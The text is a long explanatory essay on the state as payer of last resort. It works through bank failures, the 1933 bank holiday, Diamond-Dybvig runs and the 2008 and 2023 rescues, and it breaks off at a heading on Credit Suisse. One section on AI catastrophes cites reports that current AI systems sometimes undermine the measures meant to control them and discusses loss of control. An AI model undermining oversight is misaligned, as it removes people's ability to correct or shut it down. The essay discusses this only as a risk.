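# The state as loss absorber of last resort, and whether AI catastrophes could have one

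## What it means for a state to absorb a loss

A loss absorber of last resort is whoever pays when everyone ahead of them in line has run out of money. In modern economies that is usually the state. In banking crises from 1933 to 2023, states took over losses that shareholders, creditors and insurers could not bear, and some states have set up public schemes for nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics. A public backstop is a promise by a government or central bank to bear losses beyond what private parties can pay, whether the promise is written in a statute or people merely assume it. There are now proposals for a public backstop for artificial intelligence (AI), and also a claim that none could exist for the worst harms AI might cause. Both sides use the word "absorb", which covers several different operations that the example of a small bank can illustrate.

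### One failing bank

The bank has assets of 100, mostly loans it has made, and owes its depositors 90. The remaining 10 is its capital, which belongs to its owners. Then borrowers stop repaying, and the assets turn out to be worth 80, but the bank still owes 90.

The owners lose first. Their 10 was what would remain after the bank had paid everyone else, and now nothing remains. This covers half the fall, and the law determines who bears the other 10. In the United States, the *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures deposits and winds up failed banks, gives the order of payment. The costs of the winding-up are paid first. Creditors with collateral come next, up to the value of that collateral, followed by depositors, general creditors, subordinated creditors (lenders who agreed to wait behind the others),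 and shareholders. Each class must be paid in full before the next receives anything, so losses fall first on those at the bottom of the list.

Deposit insurance moves some of the depositors' losses to the FDIC's insurance fund. Suppose 72 of the 90 is in accounts below the insurance limit, generally $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 18 is above it. The FDIC pays the insured depositors their 72 and takes over their claim on the bank, which ranks equally with the claims of the uninsured depositors. Ignoring the costs of winding up the bank, there is 80 to meet claims of 90, so each claimant recovers eight-ninths. The insurance fund gets back 64 and loses 8, while the uninsured depositors get back 16 and lose 2. If the bank had instead raised 6 of its 90 from ordinary bondholders, they would have lost all 6, leaving a loss of only 4 for the fund and the uninsured depositors to share.

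Taxpayers have paid nothing so far. The fund's money comes mainly from premiums that banks pay every quarter, so the rest of the banking industry has covered the 8. The government may decide to spare the uninsured depositors their loss of 2, for fear that depositors at other banks will panic. US law normally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its fund least, but it makes an exception for systemic risk, which the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* covers. Even then, the insurance fund bears the 2 and must recover it from the banks through a special levy. If so many banks fail together that the fund runs out and the surviving banks cannot refill it in time, the state must use public money to keep the promise to depositors. Failures on that scale are a correlated loss, meaning one that hits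 many parties at once, so pooling gives no protection.

### Guarantees, loans and new capital

A state that steps in before the bank closes can do three things, and they have different effects on the same balance sheet.

The state can guarantee to pay depositors or other creditors if the bank cannot. This costs nothing at the time. If the assets are worth 80, the guarantee will eventually cost 10. If they are worth 100, and depositors were queuing only because of a rumour, the guarantee may end the queue and never cost anything.

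As lender of last resort, the central bank can lend to a solvent bank when nobody else will. If depositors want 30 back this week and the bank's assets are sound but consist of twenty-year mortgages, the central bank can lend 30 against the mortgages. The depositors get their cash, and the bank repays the loan as the mortgages come in. If the central bank makes the same loan to the bank whose assets have fallen to 80, that bank pays out the 30 and then owes 60 to depositors and 30 to the central bank. It still owes 10 more than it has, and the central bank has taken the place of the depositors who left first. In a panic, it can be very hard for the central bank to know which of the two banks it is lending to.

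The third operation is recapitalisation, in which the state puts money into the bank as capital and so takes the next losses itself. To restore the bank to its starting position, the state has to put in 20. The first 10 covers the shortfall between the bank's assets and its debts, and the state does not get it back. The second 10 is new capital to absorb later losses, and if the state has wiped out the old owners, it holds the shares that come with it. It may later sell them at a profit, or lose them if the bank's assets fall in value again. If the old owners keep their stake, part of the public's money is a gift to them, which increases moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

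To pay for all of this, the state can tax people now, or borrow from willing investors and leave later taxpayers to repay them with interest. The central bank can also create money by crediting accounts. This is the fastest source and needs neither a lender nor a vote on taxes, but it works only in a currency that the country itself issues. If prices rise as a result, everyone who holds cash or lives on a fixed income bears the cost. Whichever source the state picks, the loss of 10 remains, but different people bear it, perhaps in a different decade.

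### What a payment can move

The bank's depositors faced a financial loss, which is a fall in the value of a claim on someone else. A payment can move such a loss completely to another party. If the FDIC repays a depositor in full, the depositor is as well off as if the bank had never failed.

Physical losses, such as destroyed lives, health, land, equipment or institutions, are different because compensation doesn't undo them. Suppose the bank's assets fell by 20 because a flood wrecked the factories it had lent against. The state can repay every depositor in full, but somebody still has to give up 20 worth of other things to rebuild the factories. If the assets instead fell by 20 because frightened investors would no longer pay the old price for them, no machines have been lost, and a credible promise may restore the price. Much of the success of bank rescues comes from cases like this,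 where the panic itself caused much of the loss. The distinction isn't sharp, because a bank that collapses can take sound firms and jobs down with it, and no later payment gives people back a year they spent out of work.

Compensation can shift a financial loss to whoever pays it, but a physical injury stays with the victim. Moss (2008), in *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, describes a 1942 case in which a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress in Merced, California, and drove glass more than an inch deep. After surgery the hand still looked deformed, and for a long time she could not comb her hair with it. She sued and eventually won $2,900, which she called a lot of money. It was about three years' pay at her wage of $18 a week.

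The case did help protect other people, because it helped establish that producers pay for injuries from defective products. By 1976 the large bottlers were moving to safer packaging, partly to cut those costs. Moss compares an official estimate of 32,000 people treated in US emergency rooms for injuries from soft-drink bottles in 1974 with a handful of recorded cases in 2000. The first figure is a national extrapolation and the second is a raw count from a database, so the true fall was smaller than these figures suggest. Making someone pay for a loss can prevent the next physical loss, provided that the person or company is able to pay and knows in advance that it will have to.

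### Why the state comes last in line

David Moss, a historian of economic policy at Harvard Business School, wrote the standard account of the state in this role, *When All Else Fails: Government as the Ultimate Risk Manager* (2002). In his account, a government can shift a risk from one party to another, as bankruptcy law does when it frees a debtor at the creditors' expense. It can also spread a risk over many people, as unemployment insurance does, or reduce it directly, for example by banning lead in paint. Moss regards managing risk as an old function of government, on a par with taxing, spending and regulating. In 1811, for example, New York limited the liability of shareholders in manufacturing companies, which shifted part of the risk of failure onto the companies' creditors.

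Moss gives three reasons why the state should absorb some losses instead of leaving them to private insurers. Insurers often know less about a risk than their customers do. People misjudge risks, mostly by believing that the bad thing will happen to somebody else. And any private firm can go bankrupt, so it may be unable to keep a promise to pay in thirty years or after a disaster. This last reason matters most for a backstop. A speaker at the 1935 hearings on Social Security described the state's advantage by saying that "the Government expects to be a going concern indefinitely."

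Public expectations have grown to match. President Cleveland vetoed drought relief for Texas in 1887, arguing that "the Government should not support the people". In 2005 President Bush signed $10.5 billion of emergency aid after Hurricane Katrina and called it a down payment. During the financial crisis, Moss (2009) wrote that almost everyone now saw the government as an insurer of last resort in hard times.

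Moss's reasons explain why a state's promise is credible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave a reason in 1970 why it might also be cheap. People dislike uncertainty, and will pay something to be rid of it over and above the average loss. For a small risk, that something is roughly a/2 times the variance, where a measures the person's aversion to risk. Now take a risk with variance s² and split it equally among n taxpayers. Each carries 1/n of it. Variance goes with the square, so each faces a variance of s²/n², and the cost of bearing it is a·s²/2n² per person. Add up all n people and the total is

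a·s²/2n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. That each person's cost becomes small is no surprise. The more decisive step, as Gallagher and Snow point out, is that the sum over everybody becomes small too.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the uncertain loss has a standard deviation of $10 billion, people earn $50,000 a year, and a is 0.00004 per dollar. Spread over a million investors, the uncertainty costs $2,000 each, or $2 billion in all. Spread over 100 million taxpayers, it costs 20 cents each, or $20 million in all. The taxpayers still have to pay the average loss in full, but the extra burden of not knowing how large the loss will be nearly vanishes. The state doesn't need many different risks that average out. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind as saying that their result comes from dividing a risk among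 many people and would hold for a single project.

The argument has a condition, which Arrow and Lind stated themselves: the gain or loss must be independent of the rest of national income. Drop it and a second term appears. If the loss tends to be large when people's incomes are low, the total cost becomes

a·s²/2n + a·c

where c is the size of the (negative) covariance between the loss and one person's income. There is no n in the second term. Each taxpayer's share of the loss is smaller when there are more taxpayers, but there are more of them to suffer it at a bad moment, and the two effects cancel. In the example, let incomes vary by $2,500 and let the correlation with the loss be one half. The second term comes to $500 million, twenty-five times the first, and another 100 million taxpayers would not reduce it by a dollar.

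Public projects often break this condition. Foldes and Rees objected in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) that even an irrigation scheme raises farmers' incomes and therefore the taxes they pay, so its returns are not independent of the rest of the economy. Gollier argues in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (2025) that the vast majority of projects fail the condition because their returns are highest when the economy is doing well. He estimates the cost of valuing all projects at a single discount rate, whatever their risk, at a permanent 15 to 45 per cent of consumption. These figures come from a calibrated model that includes rare economic disasters, and the exact range is less reliable than the conclusion that the cost is large.

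A national catastrophe badly violates the condition because it destroys incomes, and therefore tax receipts, in the same year that the state has to cover the loss. Each taxpayer's share also stops being small. A $5 trillion loss spread over 100 million taxpayers is $50,000 each, a full year's income in the example, so the approximation behind the formula no longer applies. If the catastrophe kills people on a large scale, the number of taxpayers, n, also falls. A private insurer would not be a better choice, since the same event would probably bankrupt it. The state may still be best placed to bear the loss, but it can no longer do so cheaply.

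### Two kinds of AI catastrophe

Two possible disasters test these ideas hardest. The first is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, and others take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines it as having "no clear path to regaining control", and describes two ways it could happen: people gradually hand over control, or AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them. It reports that today's systems do use limited abilities to undermine such measures in certain scenarios, but treats these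 findings as evidence about components of loss of control, not as proof that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

Other definitions do not require that the loss of control be hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For a backstop, though, reversibility is what counts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Somebody might pay for an extremely costly recovery. If recovery is impossible, the same paper notes, humanity would not necessarily go extinct but could be permanently marginalized.

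The second disaster is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to kill on a large scale, for example with a biological weapon. Here the system may do exactly what its user asks. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Misuse can overlap with loss of control, since someone could release an uncontrolled system on purpose.

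The same four questions apply to these disasters as to a failed bank or a wrecked reactor. What was lost, and how much of it was money owed rather than lives, land or health? Who absorbed the loss, and in what order? Did their payments stop the loss from growing, as a guarantee can when fear is causing the damage? Which losses could no amount of money repair?

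## The bank holiday and deposit insurance of 1933

In March 1933 the United States government stopped a nationwide run on the banks within about two weeks, largely by promising to back the banks it allowed to reopen. Few depositors tested the promise, because people began bringing their cash back on the first morning that banks reopened. The promise did not cover depositors in the banks that stayed shut, and many of them lost money.

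### Three years of bank runs

American banks failed at a rate of more than 600 a year throughout the 1920s. Most of these were small rural banks that people thought badly run, and the closures caused little concern, according to the FDIC's history of deposit insurance. Late in 1930 a new wave of failures led depositors in many places to withdraw their money in cash. Banks raised the cash by cutting back loans and selling assets, which pushed down the price of the assets that other banks held. Those banks then looked weaker, and their depositors became quicker to act on rumours.

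| Year | Banks that suspended business | Losses borne by depositors |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–29 (yearly average) | 635 | $63 million |
| 1930 | 1,350 | $237 million |
| 1931 | 2,293 | $390 million |
| 1932 | 1,453 | $168 million |
| 1933 | 4,000 | $540 million |

Congress had created the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1913 to prevent such episodes, but the Fed did little. Its officials generally blamed bank failures on bad management, which they did not see as their job to correct. They also felt no responsibility for banks outside the Federal Reserve System, which accounted for most of the failures. Francis Awalt, who supervised the national banks in 1933 as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, wrote in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969) that 1,772 of the 2,290 banks that failed in 1931 were non-members. The economists Michael Bordo and David Wheelock put much of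 the blame on the Federal Reserve Act, which in their view failed to recreate the conditions that had let European central banks lend effectively in a panic.

The Federal Reserve's regional banks had some freedom to set their own policy, and Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics of 1930-31* compares two neighbouring districts. The St. Louis Fed limited its lending and refused to help non-member banks. Hundreds of banks in its district failed, lending fell and unemployment rose. In the Sixth District, where Atlanta Fed officials took a broader view of their job, the contraction slowed after the crisis and recovery began. The contrast suggests that many of the failed banks in the St. Louis district could have survived with a loan, though two districts are a small sample.

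In January 1932 the Hoover administration set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to struggling banks. By the end of the year it had authorised almost $900 million in loans to more than 4,000 banks. But in August Congress ordered it to publish the borrowers' names. Depositors saw a listing as a sign of weakness and often ran on the bank, so many banks stopped asking for help.

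### The holiday and the reopening

The final panic began in Detroit. On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to save one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, describes how this backfired by confirming people's fears about the banks, and depositors elsewhere hurried to withdraw their cash. Between 8 February and 8 March the currency in circulation rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. By 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

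People were demanding gold as well as banknotes. The law required the Federal Reserve to hold gold worth 40 per cent of the notes it issued, and by 3 March the ratio at the New York Fed had fallen to 24 per cent. The central bank was nearing the legal limit on printing the cash that depositors wanted.

President Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March. At 1 a.m. on 6 March, he ordered every bank in the country to stop all transactions (Jabaily, *Bank Holiday of 1933*). Three days later Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act. The House debated it for forty minutes, reportedly with only one copy of the bill. The Act allowed the government to put weak banks under a conservator and the RFC to buy preferred stock in banks that needed capital. It also let the Federal Reserve issue emergency notes without gold backing and lend them to banks against the banks' ordinary assets.

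The regional Reserve Banks might still have refused to lend, because their member banks owned them and their managers worried about losses. On 11 March Roosevelt therefore telegraphed that he would ask Congress to reimburse them for any losses on emergency loans. The directors of the New York Fed had already recorded in their minutes that the new law made them "in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks". They noted that the obligation was moral and not legal, and the *New York Times* soon reported that bankers held the same view.

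On the evening of 12 March Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio and told listeners it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress". Banks in the largest cities reopened the next day and others followed through the week. People queued to deposit money, and by the end of the month the public had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of what it had withdrawn since early February. Bankers expected to need few of the emergency notes.

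Many people at the time credited Roosevelt's speech. Silber thinks the speech needed real backing, because bankers and journalists would have seen through an empty assurance. In his view, the Act and the Federal Reserve's commitment to supply unlimited cash amounted to full insurance of every deposit in the reopened banks.

Roosevelt opposed formal deposit insurance and had said it would never work. The American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". But voters wanted it, and Congress created the FDIC in June. From 1 January 1934 a temporary fund covered up to $2,500 per depositor, and the limit rose to $5,000 at most banks that July. The Treasury and the Reserve Banks provided the FDIC's capital, and the insured banks paid assessments. The Treasury had to cover any shortfall.

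Nine insured banks and 52 licensed uninsured banks failed in 1934. Insured bank failures peaked for the decade at 75 in 1937. According to its yearly figures, the FDIC lost about $22 million in total from 1934 to 1940, less than a twentieth of what depositors had lost in 1933 alone.

### Why calm and panic both come true

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, 1983) explains how a promise could have this effect. In its model, as in ordinary banking, a bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and ties the money up for years. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a version with 100 depositors, which is easier to follow with each deposit set at $100.

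The bank puts the $10,000 into a project that will pay $20,000 after two years. If it stops the project after one year, it gets back only $10,000. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $128 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and an equal share of whatever is left to those who wait two years.

People have good reason to accept this deal. Someone who invested in the project directly would get $100 if they needed the money early and $200 if they did not. The bank pays less on average, but it pays more to the 25 people who need their money early.

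If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 25 × $128 = $3,200 and stops that much of the project. The other $6,800 doubles to $13,600, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors about $181. Since $181 is more than $128, none of them has a reason to withdraw early as long as they expect the others to wait.

Suppose instead that each of the 75 expects everybody else to withdraw. The bank would then owe 100 × $128 = $12,800 after the first year and could raise only $10,000. It could pay 78 people in full, and the next in line would get the last $16. Anyone who waited for the second year would get nothing, so all 75 would join the queue, and their expectation of a run would cause the bank to fail.

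There is a tipping point between these outcomes. After 56 withdrawals, the people who waited would still get about $129 each, but after 57 they would get about $126, less than if they had withdrawn. Almost anything that moves expectations past this point can start a run. Diamond's example is a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance. Even depositors who know the story is wrong may run, because they expect others to believe it.

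The project is sound in either case. The depositors collect $16,800 between them if they stay calm and only $10,000 if they panic. The missing $6,800 is output that the project would have produced, so the depositors' worry about a financial loss has caused a real economic loss. Diamond and Dybvig stress that runs do damage because healthy banks call in loans and their borrowers have to stop productive work.

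The bank could protect itself by refusing to pay more than 25 people in the first year. If everybody knew this in advance, the other 75 could be sure of their $181 and would have no reason to run. Banks often suspended payment this way before deposit insurance. But if the number of people who need cash changes from year to year, a fixed limit will sometimes shut some of them out.

The government can avoid that problem by guaranteeing that depositors will receive what the bank owes them, whatever the other depositors do. If the guarantee is credible, each of the 75 will wait for a safe $181 rather than take a safe $128 now. The bank then pays the other 25 from its own assets, and the government pays nothing.

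The government's promise is credible because it could tax or create money to cover the missing $2,800 if everyone did run. The example also assumes the project cannot fail. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that moral hazard becomes a problem once bank managers can choose risky investments, and they expect deposit insurance to need bank regulation alongside it.

### Short of cash or insolvent

A central bank can also stop a run by lending. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the British journalist and banker Walter Bagehot argued that in a panic the Bank of England should lend as much as the public asked for, on every kind of security that bankers accept in ordinary times, and at a very high rate of interest. Economists usually shorten this to "lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate."

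The high rate discourages people from borrowing as a precaution, which protects the central bank's reserve. The central bank has to lend freely because news that it had refused even one borrower with good security would spread through the market within half an hour and worsen the fear. Bagehot wanted collateral judged by its value in ordinary times because a panic makes even good assets hard to sell. He pointed to the panic of 1825, when the Bank of England initially cut back its lending and one politician thought the country was within a day of barter. The Bank then began lending by every means it could find, and Bagehot attributed its success in calming the panic to this change.

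In the example, the bank facing a full run needs $12,800 at once and owns a project that will pay $20,000 in a year. The central bank can lend it the $12,800 against the project. Even at 50 per cent interest, the bank would owe $19,200, which it could repay from the project. This bank is illiquid, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts but it cannot turn them into cash in time.

Now suppose the project has gone badly and will pay only $10,000 in the second year. The bank still owes $12,800 to the people at its counter, so it is insolvent. A loan of $12,800 would leave the central bank at least $2,800 short, and a high interest rate would only add to a debt the bank cannot pay.

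Bagehot's rule therefore works only for banks that are illiquid but solvent. He believed a central bank could safely refuse to lend to insolvent banks because unsound borrowers were "a feeble minority". That was not true of the United States in 1933. About 4,000 banks never reopened, and the FDIC's figures imply that only about 14,400 commercial banks were operating at the start of 1934.

It was also hard to tell solvent banks from insolvent ones. If both banks in the example had to sell their projects immediately for $10,000, both would look insolvent. In 1933, many American banks listed their assets at more than the market would pay, but market prices were low partly because so many banks were selling. Officials had about a week to start sorting thousands of banks.

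### What ended the panic

Federal deposit insurance cannot have ended the panic of March 1933, because the insurance began more than nine months later. The promise made in March is a better explanation, but other things also changed in the same weeks.

One factor was the dollar's link to gold. The title of Wigmore (1987), *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, suggests that people may have been fleeing an expected devaluation. In a later article, Wigmore and Peter Temin argued that share prices recovered because Roosevelt committed himself to inflation, and that the markets had been quiet during his first month in office. Silber replies that they overlooked 15 March, when the stock exchange reopened and the Dow Jones index rose by 15.34 per cent. That rise is only just statistically significant by the usual test, but it is clearer in broader measures of the market.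 Newspapers also partly credited Roosevelt's plan to cut federal spending.

The return of cash to the banks is stronger evidence for Silber than the share prices. A devaluation reduces the value of banknotes and bank deposits equally, so fear of one explains a rush for gold better than a rush for banknotes. Wigmore's own weekly figures, which Silber cites, show a gold drain of $563 million, less than a third of the rise in currency. Gold still mattered, because the Federal Reserve could hardly have promised unlimited cash while the law required gold backing for its notes and its gold stock was shrinking. Suspending that requirement for the emergency notes helped make the guarantee believable.

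The government also kept weak banks shut, and the economist Ranjit Dighe has examined how far its review of the banks restored confidence. Wigmore thought the review was too hasty to reassure anyone and lacked clear standards for choosing which banks to open. But the closures removed many banks that a guarantee could not have saved cheaply, and the RFC put new capital into others. In its report for 1934, the FDIC itself attributed the low number of failures to this public money, the disappearance of weak banks and the improving economy, and gave deposit insurance no special credit. These causes probably explain much of the calm after 1933. They are less convincing as an explanation of the turn in March, because the economy had no time to recover within two weeks and most of the work of repairing the banks was still to come.

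An article on Alt-M, a website about monetary policy, objects more broadly that most runs on commercial banks do not fit the Diamond-Dybvig model. Diamond and Dybvig themselves describe another kind of run, in which depositors withdraw because the bank's assets have fallen below its debts. The crisis of 1933 involved both self-fulfilling panic and insolvency. The farms and factories that had borrowed from the banks were hardly richer at the end of March than at the beginning, yet most of the hoarded cash had come back. The promise worked at the reopened banks because depositors' fear of loss was causing much of the loss.

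It did nothing for loans that had already gone bad. Depositors lost 15 per cent of the $3.6 billion they held in banks that suspended business in 1933.

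## The bank rescues of 2008 and 2023

Deposit insurance has protected American savers since 1934, but by 2007 large financial firms were raising much of their money elsewhere. Investment banks borrowed overnight from other firms, using bonds as collateral. Companies and pension funds kept cash in money-market funds, which bought short-term debt from banks and seemed as safe as bank deposits. These lenders had no insurance. When American house prices fell and mortgages went bad, they pulled their money out, much as depositors had in 1933, and by the end of 2008 the government was protecting most of them.

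### From Lehman to the guarantees

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion so that JPMorgan Chase could take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and Bear's creditors lost nothing. In September Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with about $613 billion of debts, could not find a buyer. The government let it fail, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Fed officials later said that Lehman had lacked the collateral the law required for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records and concluded that it probably had enough.

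Lehman's shareholders lost everything and its creditors lost much of their money. One creditor was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund of more than $60 billion that had put just over 1 per cent of its assets into Lehman's debt. On 16 September the fund announced that its shares, which investors had treated as worth a dollar, were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within days. Those funds stopped buying the short-term debt that banks and ordinary companies relied on to pay their bills.

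On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed the existing balances in money-market funds that joined its scheme. The guarantee covered more than $3 trillion, and the Treasury set aside $50 billion to back it. The run subsided, the Treasury never paid a claim, and the funds paid it about $1.2 billion in fees.

American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and as those securities fell in value it had to hand over more and more cash as collateral. On 16 September, one day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9 per cent government stake in the company. Public commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion. AIG's shareholders lost most of their stake, but many of the banks that had bought its protection ended up with the full face value of the securities it covered.

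Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 3 October 2008 with authority to spend $700 billion. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but it soon switched to recapitalising banks, which was quicker and didn't require officials to guess what the assets were worth. It put $125 billion into nine large banks at once, including some that did not want it, so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak, as the published list of Reconstruction Finance Corporation borrowers had in 1932. The Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016) records that the Treasury bought $205 billion of preferred stock from 707 institutions in total. Preferred stock pays a fixed dividend and ranks ahead of ordinary shares, so the existing owners kept their shares but would bear losses before the Treasury did.

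The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt, and the Fed lent to banks, securities dealers, foreign central banks and companies. Its emergency loans exceeded $1 trillion at their peak in late 2008.

### What the American rescue cost

TARP ended in September 2023 with the repayment of its last investment. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) put the final cost at $31 billion on $444 billion disbursed, and the Treasury Department reported almost the same figures. The table uses the Congressional Budget Office's results for TARP, which convert later receipts into their value when the money was disbursed.

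| Support | Amount | Final result for the public |
|---|---|---|
| TARP capital for banks | $245 billion | gain of $24 billion |
| TARP money for AIG | $68 billion | cost of $15 billion |
| TARP money for carmakers | $80 billion | cost of $12 billion |
| TARP support for securities markets | $19 billion | gain of $3 billion |
| TARP mortgage relief | $31 billion | cost of $31 billion |
| Money-market guarantee | over $3 trillion covered | about $1.2 billion in fees, no claims |
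| FDIC guarantee of bank debt | $346 billion at peak | about $10.4 billion in fees, $0.15 billion in claims |
| Federal Reserve emergency loans | over $1 trillion at peak | repaid with interest |

The banks repaid more than they received. Most of TARP's net cost came from grants to help homeowners avoid foreclosure, which the Treasury never expected to get back. The $15 billion cost for AIG leaves out the proceeds from selling AIG shares that the government had acquired outside TARP. The Office of Management and Budget's *Analytical Perspectives* puts those proceeds at $17.55 billion, enough to turn the cost into a small gain. TARP also excludes the largest rescue, that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed home loans. The Treasury put about $190 billion into them and has since collected more than that in dividends.

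These results understate the cost of the rescue because they leave out the risk the public took on when officials agreed to it. According to HousingWire, the Congressional Budget Office at first expected TARP to cost $356 billion. Its final report describes the outcome as near the low end of what it had thought possible, and notes that the transactions exposed the government to substantial financial risk. Free insurance on a house is valuable even if the house never burns down, and in 2008 the public gave the banks cover that no private insurer would have sold them at a price they could afford.

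### Fiscal cost and lost output

Rescuing banks is only part of the cost of a banking crisis. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, and estimates two costs for many of them. The fiscal cost is what the government spent on restructuring the financial sector, before subtracting any money it recovered. Guarantees count only if the government had to pay out on them. The output loss is the sum of the yearly differences between the pre-crisis GDP trend and actual GDP, from the year the crisis began through the third year after it, expressed as a percentage of one year's trend GDP.

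| Crisis | Fiscal cost (% of GDP) | Output loss (% of one year's GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 | 4.5 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom, 2007 | 8.8 | 25.3 |
| Germany, 2008 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Italy, 2008 | 0.7 | 32.2 |
| Netherlands, 2008 | 14.3 | 26.1 |
| Switzerland, 2008 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Japan, 1997 | 8.6 | 45.0 |
| Median, high-income countries | 6.7 | 31.8 |

The American economy then produced roughly $14.5 trillion a year, so a 30 per cent loss is more than $4 trillion. The net cost of TARP was less than a hundredth of that. American employers cut about 8.7 million jobs between early 2008 and early 2010, and employment did not recover to its old level until 2014. The government absorbed some of this loss through unemployment benefits, lower tax receipts and a large stimulus programme. But most unemployed people still had less to live on, and nobody compensated the shareholders of firms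 that closed. The rescue enabled banks to repay their creditors but left much of the damage outside the banks uncompensated.

The output figures are rough. Laeven and Valencia warn that other shocks may have caused part of the losses, and that the size of a loss depends on how one estimates the trend. A trend based on a housing boom may be higher than the economy could have sustained. Output losses also do not always far exceed fiscal costs. Chile's 1981 crisis cost its government 42.9 per cent of GDP, while the output loss was 8.6 per cent. In low- and middle-income countries, the median output loss is 10.8 per cent and the median fiscal cost is 7.5 per cent.

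The comparison also cannot show how much worse things would have been without a rescue. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to monitor TARP, said in its final report that the country had been through a "wrenching recession" but not a second Great Depression, as HousingWire reported. The panel declined to give TARP full credit for avoiding a depression, since the Fed's lending, the guarantees and the stimulus were in effect at the same time.

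Some of the damage would have come without a panic. The economists Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong studied bank share prices in 46 countries and found that large falls predicted weaker output and lending even where no panic followed. In the United States, households had borrowed against houses whose prices then dropped, and they cut spending to pay down debt. Protecting the banks' creditors didn't restore the wealth those households had lost.

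### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature

The failures of March 2023 were smaller and faster. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California took deposits mostly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. The bonds were in little danger of default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Over the next two days depositors withdrew more than $10 billion from Signature Bank in New York, about a fifth of its deposits. Around 90 per cent of the deposits at both banks were above the insurance limit, according to Laeven and Valencia.

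Regulators closed SVB on 10 March 2023 and Signature two days later. Neither bank had previously been considered systemically important, but on 12 March the Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception to the FDIC's least-cost rule, and the FDIC protected every depositor in full. Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, had $3.3 billion at SVB and got all of it back. Shareholders and unsecured bondholders were not protected.

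The same day, the Fed announced a new lending facility for other banks. Suppose a bank had paid 100 for a bond now worth 80. A central bank lending against the market price would offer at most 80. The new facility lent the full 100 for up to a year, so a bank facing withdrawals did not have to sell the bond and take the loss. This followed Bagehot's advice on collateral but not on interest, because the facility charged little more than the market rate. If the bank had failed, the Fed would have held a bond worth 80 and a claim on the bank for the remaining 20. The Treasury set aside $25 billion to cover such losses and did not need it.

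The FDIC first estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors cost $15.8 billion, and by March 2024 it had raised the estimate to $19.2 billion. *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection* (Felton, 2025) gives $16.7 billion as of September 2025. To recover the cost, the FDIC chose to charge the banks it considered to have benefited most (*Final Rule on Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination*, 2023).

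The charge is based on the uninsured deposits a bank reported at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. The rate was 0.0336 per cent a quarter for seven quarters, and the FDIC then cut it to 0.0297 per cent for the eighth to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid $33.6 million in each of the first seven quarters and about $265 million in all. The final bill still depends on a lawsuit in which SVB's former parent company is claiming $1.71 billion as a depositor.

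Taxpayers therefore paid nothing in the end for SVB's and Signature's depositors, although the surviving banks may have passed some of the charge on to their customers and shareholders. Many banks survived to pay it because the run did not spread far. However, First Republic, another regional bank with many uninsured depositors, failed on 1 May even though eleven large banks had deposited money in it in March. Laeven and Valencia credit early intervention with preventing a wider crisis and do not class the episode as systemic.

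### Credit Suisse

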